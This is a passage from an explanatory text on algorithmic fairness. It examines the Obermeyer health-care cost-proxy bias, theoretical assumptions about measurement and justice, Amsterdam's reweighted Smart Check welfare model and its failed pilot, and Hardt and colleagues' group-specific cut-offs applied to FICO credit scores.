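Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of their data and tested them on the remaining third. They trained each model in the same way but to predict a different target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
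|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own target and reasonably well on the others, with gaps of less than five percentage points. But the Black share of the selected patients nearly doubles from the first model to the last.

In the study's best-known result, Obermeyer and colleagues report that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They simulated this by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation uses each patient's actual conditions, which a model would have to predict, and it never brings in sick white patients from below the cut-off. The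 26.7% figure is therefore a better guide to what changing the target would do.

Doctors could overrule the score but corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each score band. That difference could easily be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

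The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the features and training procedure the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers can fix this kind of bias by changing the labels, without any special fairness technique in training.

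They treat cost as a reasonable choice, since the programme exists partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Avoidable cost suits a programme meant to prevent emergencies. A count of chronic conditions suits one meant to manage long-term illness, although it gives every condition the same weight. All of these targets rely on health systems' assumption that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from the programme. A health system that switches from predicting cost to predicting illness therefore corrects a measurement and also changes its view of whom the programme is for.

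*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before use, proposes checking scores against a measure of need that does not depend on the training label, such as the urgency level a nurse records. If different measures lead to different verdicts, it advises evaluators to look for a better measure before drawing a conclusion. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (2025), Coots, Linn and colleagues recommend that developers start from the consequences for patients. They found that popular ways of making health algorithms fairer can leave patients of every racial group worse off.

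### Two assumptions about what data show

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, had already introduced terms for this problem. Their *construct space* contains the characteristics a decision-maker would ideally use, such as need for care. The *observed space* contains the measurements that stand in for them, such as cost. In their main example, a college wants applicants with perseverance but sees only their answers to a survey about it. Measurement bias arises when the step from construct to observation distorts one group's characteristics more than another's. Friedler and colleagues applied these ideas to a model's features, and *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?* extends them to the target, which caused the problem in the hospital.

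Nobody can see the construct space directly, so a developer has to assume something about it. One assumption is "what you see is what you get", the worldview that Mahoney and colleagues applied to SAT scores. Formally, the distance between any two people p and q hardly changes when measurements replace the real characteristics:

|d(p, q) − d(record of p, record of q)| ≤ ε, for some small ε

If this holds, a rule that treats similar records similarly also treats similar people similarly, which is individual fairness. Even then, a yes-or-no decision cannot satisfy individual fairness completely, because two almost identical people can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) adds that calibration also fits this worldview, because it lets outcomes differ between groups as much as the recorded base rates do.

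The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that all groups have almost the same distribution in the construct space. Friedler and colleagues proved that under this assumption, demographic parity keeps the process from treating groups differently.

Both assumptions can be false, because one is about measurement and the other is about people. In that case neither remedy works. Treating similar records similarly passes on the measurement error, while requiring equal rates also erases a real difference between the groups.

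Black patients at the hospital had 1.9 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 1.2, a difference of 58%, while average costs differed by only 12%. Cost therefore made the groups look more alike in illness than they were. A standard correction for demographic parity would have made matters worse. Black patients were 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so equal selection rates would have reduced their share to 11.9% and taken places away from them, although they were already sicker than white patients with the same scores.

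Better measurement helped where both assumptions failed. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) observes that people usually cannot measure the construct, so they have to make assumptions about it. The hospital was lucky to have diagnoses and laboratory values. But these are imperfect too, since *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis among the known faults of medical data. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits, so their records may have missed some illnesses and understated the gap.

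### Faulty measurement and unjust life chances

Friedler and colleagues allowed a second reading of "we're all equal". Under this reading, groups may differ today, but a decision-maker should treat them as equal because the differences come from circumstances outside people's control, such as bad schools. They used one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, separate the two readings because the moral reasons behind them differ. They add a *potential space*, which contains what people could become given their innate endowments. They use "life's bias" to mean whatever makes groups with the same potential end up with different abilities.

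An example from Binns illustrates the difference between bias in measurement and bias that arose earlier. A bank's records show women repaying loans less reliably than men. Lenders may have allowed men more delays, which would make the records misleading. Or women may more often be single parents with unpredictable expenses, so the records are right about repayment and the bias arose earlier. Better records would correct the bias only in the first case. In the second, they would still show women repaying less reliably.

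Whether life's bias is unjust depends on a theory of justice. Luck egalitarians object to inequalities that people are not responsible for. John Rawls accepted some inequalities that come from natural talent, as long as social class plays no part and the worst-off gain as much as possible. On another view, parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if this is more common in some cultures and gives those children an advantage.

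The most plausible general rule that Hertweck and colleagues can formulate is that a decision-maker should use demographic parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and there is either measurement bias or unjust life's bias. They reject it using two invented cases.

In one case, all babies have the same innate risk of a painful congenital disorder, but discrimination forces one group to live near polluting factories, so more of its babies develop the disorder. A treatment during pregnancy prevents it but gives the child recurrent migraines. A perfectly accurate test selects more pregnancies from the polluted area. Demographic parity is wrong here despite the injustice, because equal selection rates would mean leaving some babies who need the treatment without it or giving migraines to babies who don't need it.

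In the other case, drones rescue people from a flood. One group lives mostly in a dense city, where each drone saves more people, and the other lives mostly in the suburbs. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness favours equal chances of rescue, balanced against the number of lives saved, even if nobody suffered an injustice and the data are accurate. They admit this case is less conclusive, and someone who cares only about saving the most people would reject their conclusion.

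The congenital disorder case resembles the hospital case. Suppose Black and white patients had equal potential for good health and unjust conditions caused the whole difference in illness. The rule would then recommend equal selection rates, which would give Black patients fewer places, even though the injustice is a reason to treat more of the resulting illness. Equal rates make more sense for something that benefits everyone who gets it, such as a job interview. People's moral claims to a benefit also matter for credit scores.

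| Assumption | Intervention it supports | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Records show people as they are | Keep the target and treat similar records similarly | Select by predicted cost |
| Groups are equal but records make them look different | Demographic parity, or changing the data to remove the gap | Select Black and white patients at equal rates |
| Records are faulty and groups may differ | Find a better measure | Select by predicted illness |
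| Records are right but life chances were unjust | Equal rates if selection benefits everyone, otherwise help according to present need | Select by predicted illness and work on its causes |

### Why the data cannot decide

Suppose a firm rates 50% of its men and 30% of its women as high performers. The ratings may be accurate, with the gap resulting from free choices about how to work. Or half of the women may also perform well, but managers wrongly mark down two in five of those women. Or the ratings may be accurate, but the firm gave women worse training. The ratings would look the same in all three cases, but only the second calls for correcting them as errors.

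Simulations show the same problem. In the experiments of *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), measurement bias and historical bias left very similar patterns in the data but required different corrections. Imposing demographic parity improved all the group criteria when the target was mismeasured, but historical bias led to clear trade-offs between the methods. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) generates its data with a model by Baumann and colleagues and notes that, in this model, the two biases are mathematically equivalent when they affect the target. The model has a separate parameter for each only to show where the bias came from.

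Data can still rule out some combinations of assumptions. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, study label bias in which the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true label. If p is the true chance of a good rating for people with certain features, the recorded chance is

q = (1 − m) × p + f × (1 − p)

where m is the share of good ratings that someone wrongly lowered and f the share of bad ratings that someone wrongly raised. In the second explanation of the firm's ratings, m is 0.4 for women and everything else is accurate. If men and women with the same features also perform equally well, women's recorded chance should be 60% of men's for every combination of features. If it were 60% for engineers and 90% for sales staff, at least one of these assumptions would be false. But a constant 60% would not prove them true, since a real difference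 in performance could produce the same pattern.

Knowing the causes of a disparity helps to separate faulty measurement from unequal life chances, but it may not settle whether the disparity is wrong. The textbook chapter *A broader view of discrimination* discusses a study of Uber drivers that found women earned 7% less per hour than men. The study attributed the whole gap to where people drove, how experienced they were and how fast they drove, and found no discrimination. The chapter accepts the technical findings but argues that all three factors could plausibly count as discrimination. For example, women may avoid lucrative areas because those areas are unsafe for them, or gain less experience because harassment drives them off the platform. The chapter adds that Uber could make harassment easier to report without first deciding whether the pay gap is discriminatory.

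### Whether correcting data means calling them wrong

Friedler and colleagues come close to saying that pre-processing always presupposes that the data are wrong, which would mean that a developer could not use it without taking a position on measurement. They suggest that methods which change the training data can be seen as attempts to reconstruct the construct space, on the assumption that groups are equal there. Favier and colleagues likewise treat a dataset as a distorted picture of a fair world that the developer tries to recover. On that view, the developer has to change the labels that are wrong. Raising the risk scores of randomly chosen Black patients would increase their number in the programme without reaching the sickest.

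The hospital's cost figures were correct but were a poor stand-in for need, so the claim that they were "wrong" has to mean that they were unsuitable for this purpose.

Even in this weaker sense, the claim does not hold for every correction. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish statistical bias, where data misrepresent the world as it is, from societal bias, where accurate data record objectionable social structures. A firm that gave women worse training might adjust its accurate ratings before building a hiring model, so that the model does not repeat the effects of that treatment. Favier and colleagues also describe an older approach that treats fairness criteria as constraints the law should enforce. A company could change its training data to meet such a constraint without judging whether the records were accurate. Reweighting, which Amsterdam used for its welfare check, does not alter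 the individual records.

A developer who corrects data for a moral reason needs to believe that a model trained on the original data would lead to worse decisions. The reason for that belief affects how to judge the result. If the recorded target is faulty, lower accuracy on it may be an improvement. Favier and colleagues cite experiments by Wick and colleagues on synthetic data, in which models with a fairness correction were sometimes more accurate on unbiased data than models without one. If the records are accurate and the developer objects to the conditions that produced them, the lost accuracy leaves somebody worse off.

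Faulty records also affect fairness criteria. Equal opportunity compares people whose recorded outcome is good, so the women whom managers wrongly marked down would be left out of the comparison. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) found that criteria differ considerably in how well they withstand such errors, and that applying them naively to biased data can increase unfairness. So a developer who adjusts a model's decisions instead of its training data still has to ask whether the recorded outcomes are right.

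## Amsterdam's welfare check and the reweighting of training data

Amsterdam corrected its training data without identifying any particular record as wrong. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. A test showed that it wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants, so the city changed how much each past case counted in training, and the gap nearly closed. In a live pilot in 2023, the model wrongly flagged other applicants more often than migrants.

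### What the city set out to build

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and passes the doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and in some cases visit the home unannounced. The city finds no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, according to official figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and do so more accurately.

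People who receive too much welfare have to pay it back, which can put them in debt. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city cared less about catching fraudsters than about keeping applicants out of debt. Officials also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child-care benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over it in 2021.

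Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from its features so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, such as earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators. In *Researchworthiness*, its public description of the system in the Algorithm Register, the city stressed that an employee would check each flagged application before a full investigation began and that another employee would make the final decision.

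The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical audit by an investigative newsroom, identifies two weaknesses in these records. As the city admitted, the target label, "investigation worthy", was partly a matter of opinion, so any prejudice among past investigators could have affected the labels. The records also covered only people already selected for investigation. More than half of these people had the label, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of people in their ordinary work.

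### Four measures of the same model

European privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the newsroom's tests itself and sent back totals. These are the figures for the original model, where a "positive" means a flag.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged: (TP + FP) / all | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate: FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
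| False positive share: FP / all | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate: FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

The base rates can be calculated from the last two rows. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of a group that did not deserve an investigation, which is 13.70/25.86 = 53% for Dutch applicants and 17.68/43.88 = 40% for non-Dutch applicants. The base rates are therefore about 47% and 60%, both far above 7%. They measure how often officials applied a label, which may differ from how often applicants did anything wrong.

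Because the base rates differed so much, some of the fairness measures were bound to conflict, as they did for COMPAS. Flagged Dutch applicants were more likely to be innocent than flagged non-Dutch applicants, but innocent non-Dutch applicants were far more likely to be flagged than innocent Dutch applicants.

In the same figures, the model missed about 56% of the Dutch applications that deserved an investigation and 41% of the non-Dutch ones. Anyone who sees an investigation as a threat will consider a miss lucky for the applicant. But the city argued for Smart Check on the grounds that early checks protect people from debt, and by that reasoning Dutch applicants with errors in their paperwork were the neglected group.

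Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city considered how a groundless investigation affects people and wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly concerned with the efficiency of the predictions rather than their overall effect on vulnerable groups.

This is a moral reason, openly given, and it fits the harm in question. But the measure spreads the burden over everyone in a group, including people whose applications did deserve an investigation. It can be written as

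FP / all = (1 − p) × FPR

where p is the base rate. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of both groups, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants, against 26% for Dutch applicants. An innocent non-Dutch applicant would have run about a third more risk than an innocent Dutch one, in a system that met the city's definition of fairness. Someone who thinks the duty is owed to innocent individuals, rather than to nationalities as a whole, would have chosen the false positive rate.

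The false positive share is easier to calculate, because an auditor only has to check the people the model flagged. To calculate the false positive rate, the auditor also has to know how many of the people it didn't flag were innocent.

### How reweighing works

The method that Amsterdam turned to, reweighing or reweighting, comes from Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. They had also proposed "massaging", which changes the labels of borderline cases, but considered it rather intrusive. Reweighing instead gives each record the weight

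w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of records that would have both this group and this label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually have both. Combinations that are rarer than expected get a weight above 1, and those that are more common than expected get a weight below 1.

Suppose a city has 1,000 past investigations, 600 of people with a Western nationality and 400 of people with a non-Western one. Investigators labelled 45% of the Western group and 60% of the non-Western group as worth investigating, or 51% overall.

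| Invented records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 270 | 0.6 × 0.51 / 0.27 = 1.13 | 306 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 330 | 0.6 × 0.49 / 0.33 = 0.89 | 294 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 0.4 × 0.51 / 0.24 = 0.85 | 204 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 0.4 × 0.49 / 0.16 = 1.23 | 196 |

After weighting, the base rate is 51% in both groups (306 of 600 and 204 of 400). During training, the algorithm multiplies the penalty for each error by the record's weight. The penalty is now larger for giving an innocent non-Western applicant a high score and smaller for giving a guilty one a low score, so the model learns to score non-Western applicants lower. Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions.

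In one of the situations Kamiran and Calders had in mind, different researchers survey patients at different hospitals, and some are quicker than others to record that a patient is anxious. An analyst who reweighs this data assumes that the gap in recorded anxiety between hospitals comes from the researchers. Amsterdam could have made a similar argument, given how subjective its labels were. But the formula gives the same weights whether or not the gap is real, so it cannot show whether that argument is right.

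### Whether the method fits the city's criterion

Kamiran and Calders define discrimination as a difference between groups in the rate of positive decisions, so reweighing aims at demographic parity. The city was measuring the false positive share, which is the share of a group flagged multiplied by that group's false discovery rate. If reweighing had worked perfectly, Smart Check would have flagged both groups equally often. That would have overshot the city's target and left Dutch applicants worse off, with the larger false positive share, because a higher proportion of their flags were false alarms. With the false discovery rates in the table, equal false positive shares would require the model to keep flagging non-Dutch applicants about 19% more often than Dutch applicants.

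How far the method goes in practice depends on the model. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, work out the case of a plain logistic regression that knows each person's group. There, reweighing moves the log-odds of everyone in group g by

logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | G = g), with logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

In the invented records, reweighting raises Western applicants' scores by 0.24 in log-odds and lowers non-Western applicants' scores by 0.37. With a cut-off of 0.56, this has the same effect as flagging Western applicants above 0.50 and non-Western applicants above 0.65 on the original scores. A correction to the training data can therefore amount to a separate cut-off for each group, without anyone having to set or defend two cut-offs. Non-Western applicants' scores move further because they are the smaller group, so the overall base rate is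 closer to the Western applicants' rate.

Smart Check did not have nationality as an input, so the weights could affect scores only through features that differed between nationalities. This makes the result harder to predict, and the weights may also change the scores of people with similar features but a different nationality.

Ionescu and colleagues also measured the effect in 3,000 rounds of simulated data with accurate labels. When one group made up a fifth of the population and had the higher base rate (13.5% against 10%), reweighing halved the difference in the rate of positive predictions, from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points. But the model then missed 36.8% of that group's true cases, up from 30.7%. This increase accounted for about three quarters of the reduction in the gap in missed cases between the groups, an example of levelling down. Overall accuracy barely changed for any of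 the six types of model they tried, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed these effects. One of the six, a decision tree, had almost no gap in missed cases before reweighing and a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction afterwards.

In their medical examples, a positive prediction leads to help, so the correction disadvantages the group with the higher base rate. In Amsterdam, a positive prediction leads to an investigation, so the same correction reduces scrutiny of the group with the higher base rate and puts more innocent people from the other group under suspicion.

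Developers can also choose weights to equalise error rates. Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, found that if developers change only the weights, equalised odds requires the same weighted base rate in every group. Reweighing meets this condition, but the condition is not sufficient. Even their method, which sets every group's weighted base rate to 50%, guarantees only that the differences between groups in true positive and false positive rates average to zero in the training data, measured on scores before any cut-off. One group could have a false positive rate ten points higher than another's and a true positive rate ten points lower, and the average would still be zero. Since just over half of Amsterdam's training records had the label, reweighing would have produced nearly the same balance as their method, but it would have given no guarantee about false positives alone,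 which were what the city cared about.

Separate cut-offs for each nationality would have let the city target false positives directly. But the city would have had to look up each applicant's nationality before deciding whom to investigate, after a scandal about suspicion based on nationality. Reweighing uses nationality only in training. Kamiran and Calders designed it that way partly because they thought it contradictory to use a protected attribute in decisions that should not depend on it.

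### Results before the pilot

The city first tried the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

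Unusually, the city ran the same test on its caseworkers. Their bias was the opposite of the model's, as they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. This may help explain the model's bias. If caseworkers referred Dutch applicants for investigation on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would have found nothing wrong, and a model trained on the results would have learned that Dutch applicants were low risk. Prejudice in the labels could also have produced the model's bias.

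After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the project could continue "because it was fair". In its Algorithm Register entry, the city claimed that treatment was more equal than under the existing process for almost all sensitive characteristics.

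The city corrected only for nationality, and men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The gap in false discovery rates widened substantially. Full-time parents had a higher false positive rate than other applicants even before reweighting, and Lighthouse Reports found that the weights increased the difference. The city later said that its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children. The difference may have grown because parents shared some features with the Western applicants whose scores the weights raised, though nobody has shown this.

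Flagging fewer non-Dutch and more Dutch applicants narrows three of the four gaps in the table and widens only the gap in false discovery rates. The false positive share reaches equality first, because it starts with the smallest of the three gaps in relative terms. Until then, the city was accepting a wider gap on one measure in exchange for narrower gaps on three, and someone who cares mostly about innocent applicants has good reason to accept that trade. Lighthouse Reports is therefore a little too strong in comparing the process to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

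### The reversal in the pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighted model's wrongful flags now fell mostly on the opposite groups. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and its flags were correct barely more often than the caseworkers' flags. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the model as both biased and ineffective.

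The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a milder account. It says the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile, especially because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports, this left the city with no parallel results to compare it with.

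"Inconclusive" is easier to defend as a description of the bias results. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, wrongly flagging women 22% more often would mean 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 wrongly flagged men. Chance could produce a difference of that size. But the city would continue only if it was certain that the model did not discriminate, so it could stop without proving discrimination. A pilot of this size could hardly have provided that certainty.

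More than half of the cases in the training data deserved an investigation, but far fewer ordinary applicants did. The cut-off of 0.56 was therefore too low, and the model flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study what happens to fairness when base rates change between training and use. They assume that within each group, the distribution of features stays the same among people who deserve a positive prediction and among those who don't. True and false positive rates then stay the same, so a model that met equalised odds before the shift still meets it afterwards. The share of people flagged and the predictive values change, and a useful model can satisfy demographic parity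 both before and after the shift only by coincidence.

The false positive share must change as well, since it equals (1 − p) × FPR. Amsterdam had therefore chosen a criterion that was unlikely to hold when the model moved from past investigations to ordinary applicants. But this does not explain the direction of the change. Suppose reweighting had made the false positive shares equal, with base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, and false positive rates of 26% and 34%. If 7% of each group deserved an investigation in the pilot, the shares would become 0.93 × 26% = 24% for Dutch applicants and 0.93 × 34% = 32% for non-Dutch applicants. The original bias would have returned, but the opposite happened in the pilot.

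So either something else changed or the reversal was partly noise. The assumption that innocent people in the training data resemble innocent applicants probably failed, because those in the data had all seemed suspicious enough to investigate, and most innocent applicants do not. The weights corrected for a difference between nationalities among investigated people. If that difference was smaller or absent among ordinary applicants, the correction was too large for them. This would fit the reversal, but testing it would require individual records.

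The auditors' evidence was also limited, because they had only separate totals for each of eight characteristics and had to trust the city's calculations. When the city re-ran parts of its analysis, it could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets, and its figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding would explain. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation and considers the results substantively the same.

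### Objections to the project as a whole

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, had opposed Smart Check since before the first test. After the city presented the plan in late 2021, the council objected to year of birth as a risk factor, and the city removed age and several other variables. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was "disproportionate". Reweighting the training data would not resolve that objection, because it would apply equally to a model with identical error rates for every group.

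Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected to reweighting by nationality. He argued that it might reduce bias against migrants overall but still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect. Nobody could check this from the totals the city shared, because none of them combined two characteristics. In November 2023 he advised the city to stop, arguing that the risk of automating unequal treatment was unavoidable and that nobody had shown the system to be necessary. He also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. That would change what the model predicts, as replacing cost with illness did in the US health-care score, and the people it flagged would be offered help.

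Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. De Koning had wanted another year of testing. Council member Elisabeth IJmker, who learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to launch, thought the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified at all.

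Amsterdam returned to screening by caseworkers, which the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said the council had always called the existing process discriminatory. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told reporters that stopping was also a decision, in favour of a process with its own biases. The city promised a report on those biases but had postponed it several times by the time the Pulitzer Center story appeared in June 2025.

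## Credit scores and a separate cut-off for each group

Reweighting can shift scores enough to have the same effect as a separate cut-off for each group, without anyone stating the cut-offs. The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues sets them explicitly. Its best-known test uses US credit scores. Its moral difficulties are also easiest to see in lending, because a loan can leave the borrower worse off.

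### From one score to several cut-offs

The developer needs each past borrower's score, group and outcome, but not the features behind the score. For each group, the developer draws a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, on which each point represents a possible cut-off. The horizontal axis shows the false positive rate, here the share of defaulters who get a loan, and the vertical axis shows the true positive rate, the share of repayers who get one. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the cut-off is so high that nobody qualifies, and runs up and to the right as the cut-off falls, until everybody qualifies. The better the score separates repayers from defaulters in a group, the closer that group's curve comes to the top left corner.

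In this invented example, the score is more informative for group A than for group B.

| Cut-off | Defaulters approved | Repayers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, strict | 10% | 50% |
| Group A, middle | 20% | 70% |
| Group A, lenient | 50% | 90% |
| Group B | 20% | 60% |

Equal opportunity requires only that the two points be at the same height, so one fixed cut-off per group is enough. The lender can keep group B's cut-off and choose one for group A between the strict and middle cut-offs, where 60% of group A's repayers qualify.

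Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point. If the curves cross, the lender can set each group's cut-off at the crossing, but the curves may meet only in the corners, where the lender approves nobody or everybody. In the example, no fixed cut-off for group A approves exactly 20% of defaulters and 60% of repayers, because group A's curve is above that point.

The lender can solve the problem with a lottery. It approves everyone in group A above the strict cut-off, refuses everyone below the lenient one, and gives each person in between a one-in-four chance of approval. 40% of group A's repayers and 40% of its defaulters fall between the two cut-offs, so the lottery raises the approval rate for each by 10 percentage points. The lender then approves 60% of group A's repayers and 20% of its defaulters, the same rates as in group B.

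With lotteries of this kind, a lender can reach any point between a group's curve and the diagonal, where the score is no better than chance. Both groups can reach only the points under both curves. The best of these points lie on whichever curve is lower, and the lender picks the one that costs it least. Hardt and colleagues proved that if the original score is close to the best possible, the total loss from the adjusted decisions, whoever bears it, is close to the smallest that any method could achieve under the same criterion. They also advised lenders to try better features and more data before using the method.

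### The FICO case study

FICO scores are credit scores that US lenders commonly use, on a scale from 300 to 850. Hardt and colleagues studied a sample of 301,536 scores from 2003 for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers. They defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Lenders often require a score of 620 for their best rates, and 82% of people with that score did not default. Hardt and colleagues therefore assumed that a lender makes money on people whose chance of avoiding default is above 82%.

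| Rule | Cut-off | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each race, the score at which 82% do not default | 100% |
| Single cut-off | 620 for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | For each race, the score at which an equal share of non-defaulters qualifies | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Two for each race, with a lottery in between | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | For each race, the score at which an equal share of all people qualifies | 69.8% |

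Within each race, the cut-off for equal opportunity and the average cut-off for equalised odds were between those for maximum profit and demographic parity.

The most profitable rule sets a different cut-off for each racial group, because the same score corresponds to different default rates in different groups. A separate cut-off therefore does not necessarily favour a disadvantaged group. Among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people under both the most profitable rule and the single cut-off, but more likely to qualify under demographic parity.

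Equal opportunity costs the lender 7.2% of its maximum profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity costs. Equalised odds costs 19.8%, because the lender has to treat every group as if it were as hard to predict as the hardest one, and so can no longer benefit from the score's greater accuracy for white borrowers. These figures describe a simplified lender. The study used default on any account because the chance of default on a particular new loan was only about 2% at a score of 620, and the higher rate shows the differences between the criteria more clearly.

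The moral argument for the method is about who should bear the burden of poor predictions. A lender with no constraint has little reason to learn how to assess a small group, and as a result it refuses good borrowers in that group. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to approve as large a share of these borrowers as of good borrowers in other groups, and it loses money until it learns to tell them apart from defaulters. Hardt and colleagues think the lender should bear the burden because it can invest in better prediction and an applicant cannot.

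The argument is weaker for equalised odds, because borrowers as well as the lender then lose out from the lender's ignorance. Equalised odds gives the lender a stronger incentive, but it also makes lending more cautious, so non-defaulters in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan.

### What the cut-offs assume about mistakes

In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy start from a standard result about cut-offs. If a score is calibrated, the best cut-off is

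t = (c(FP) − c(TN)) / (c(FP) − c(TN) + c(FN) − c(TP))

where c is the cost of each outcome. The bank in the first loan example has c(FP) = 4, c(TP) = −1 and no other costs, which gives its cut-off of 0.8. If the same bank uses 0.6 for group B, it acts as if a default in that group cost only 1.5 units.

A bank may have a good reason to give more weight to wrongful refusals in one group. If past injustice raised that group's default rate, its members could reasonably object to a system that repeats the effects in its refusals. But with this method, the bank picks a criterion and software finds the most profitable cut-offs that satisfy it. The implied costs depend on the shape of the curves rather than on a reason of this kind, so the bank may never have considered whether 1.5 is the right number.

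A common objection is that separate cut-offs give up the single standard that Corbett-Davies and colleagues valued. This objection depends on the scores being accurate. Weerts and colleagues describe a firm whose managers mark down everyone in one group by roughly the same amount. Members of that group must then do better work than others to meet a single cut-off, so a lower cut-off for them restores the common standard. If the scores are accurate, a lower cut-off is a different standard and needs a justification, such as unjust circumstances.

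The lottery is harder to defend. Two applicants with the same record can get different answers, and nothing either of them did explains the difference. It is also hard to hold anyone accountable for the result. Weerts and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the defence that the lottery applies only to borderline cases, where the evidence is weak anyway. A model's middling scores may reflect too little data about a group rather than real uncertainty about its members, and nothing in the method limits how wide the band of scores decided by lottery can be. For the FICO scores, Hardt and colleagues chose the bands that contained the fewest people, which reduces the number affected but doesn't limit it. In the invented example, the lottery decides the outcome for 40% of group A.

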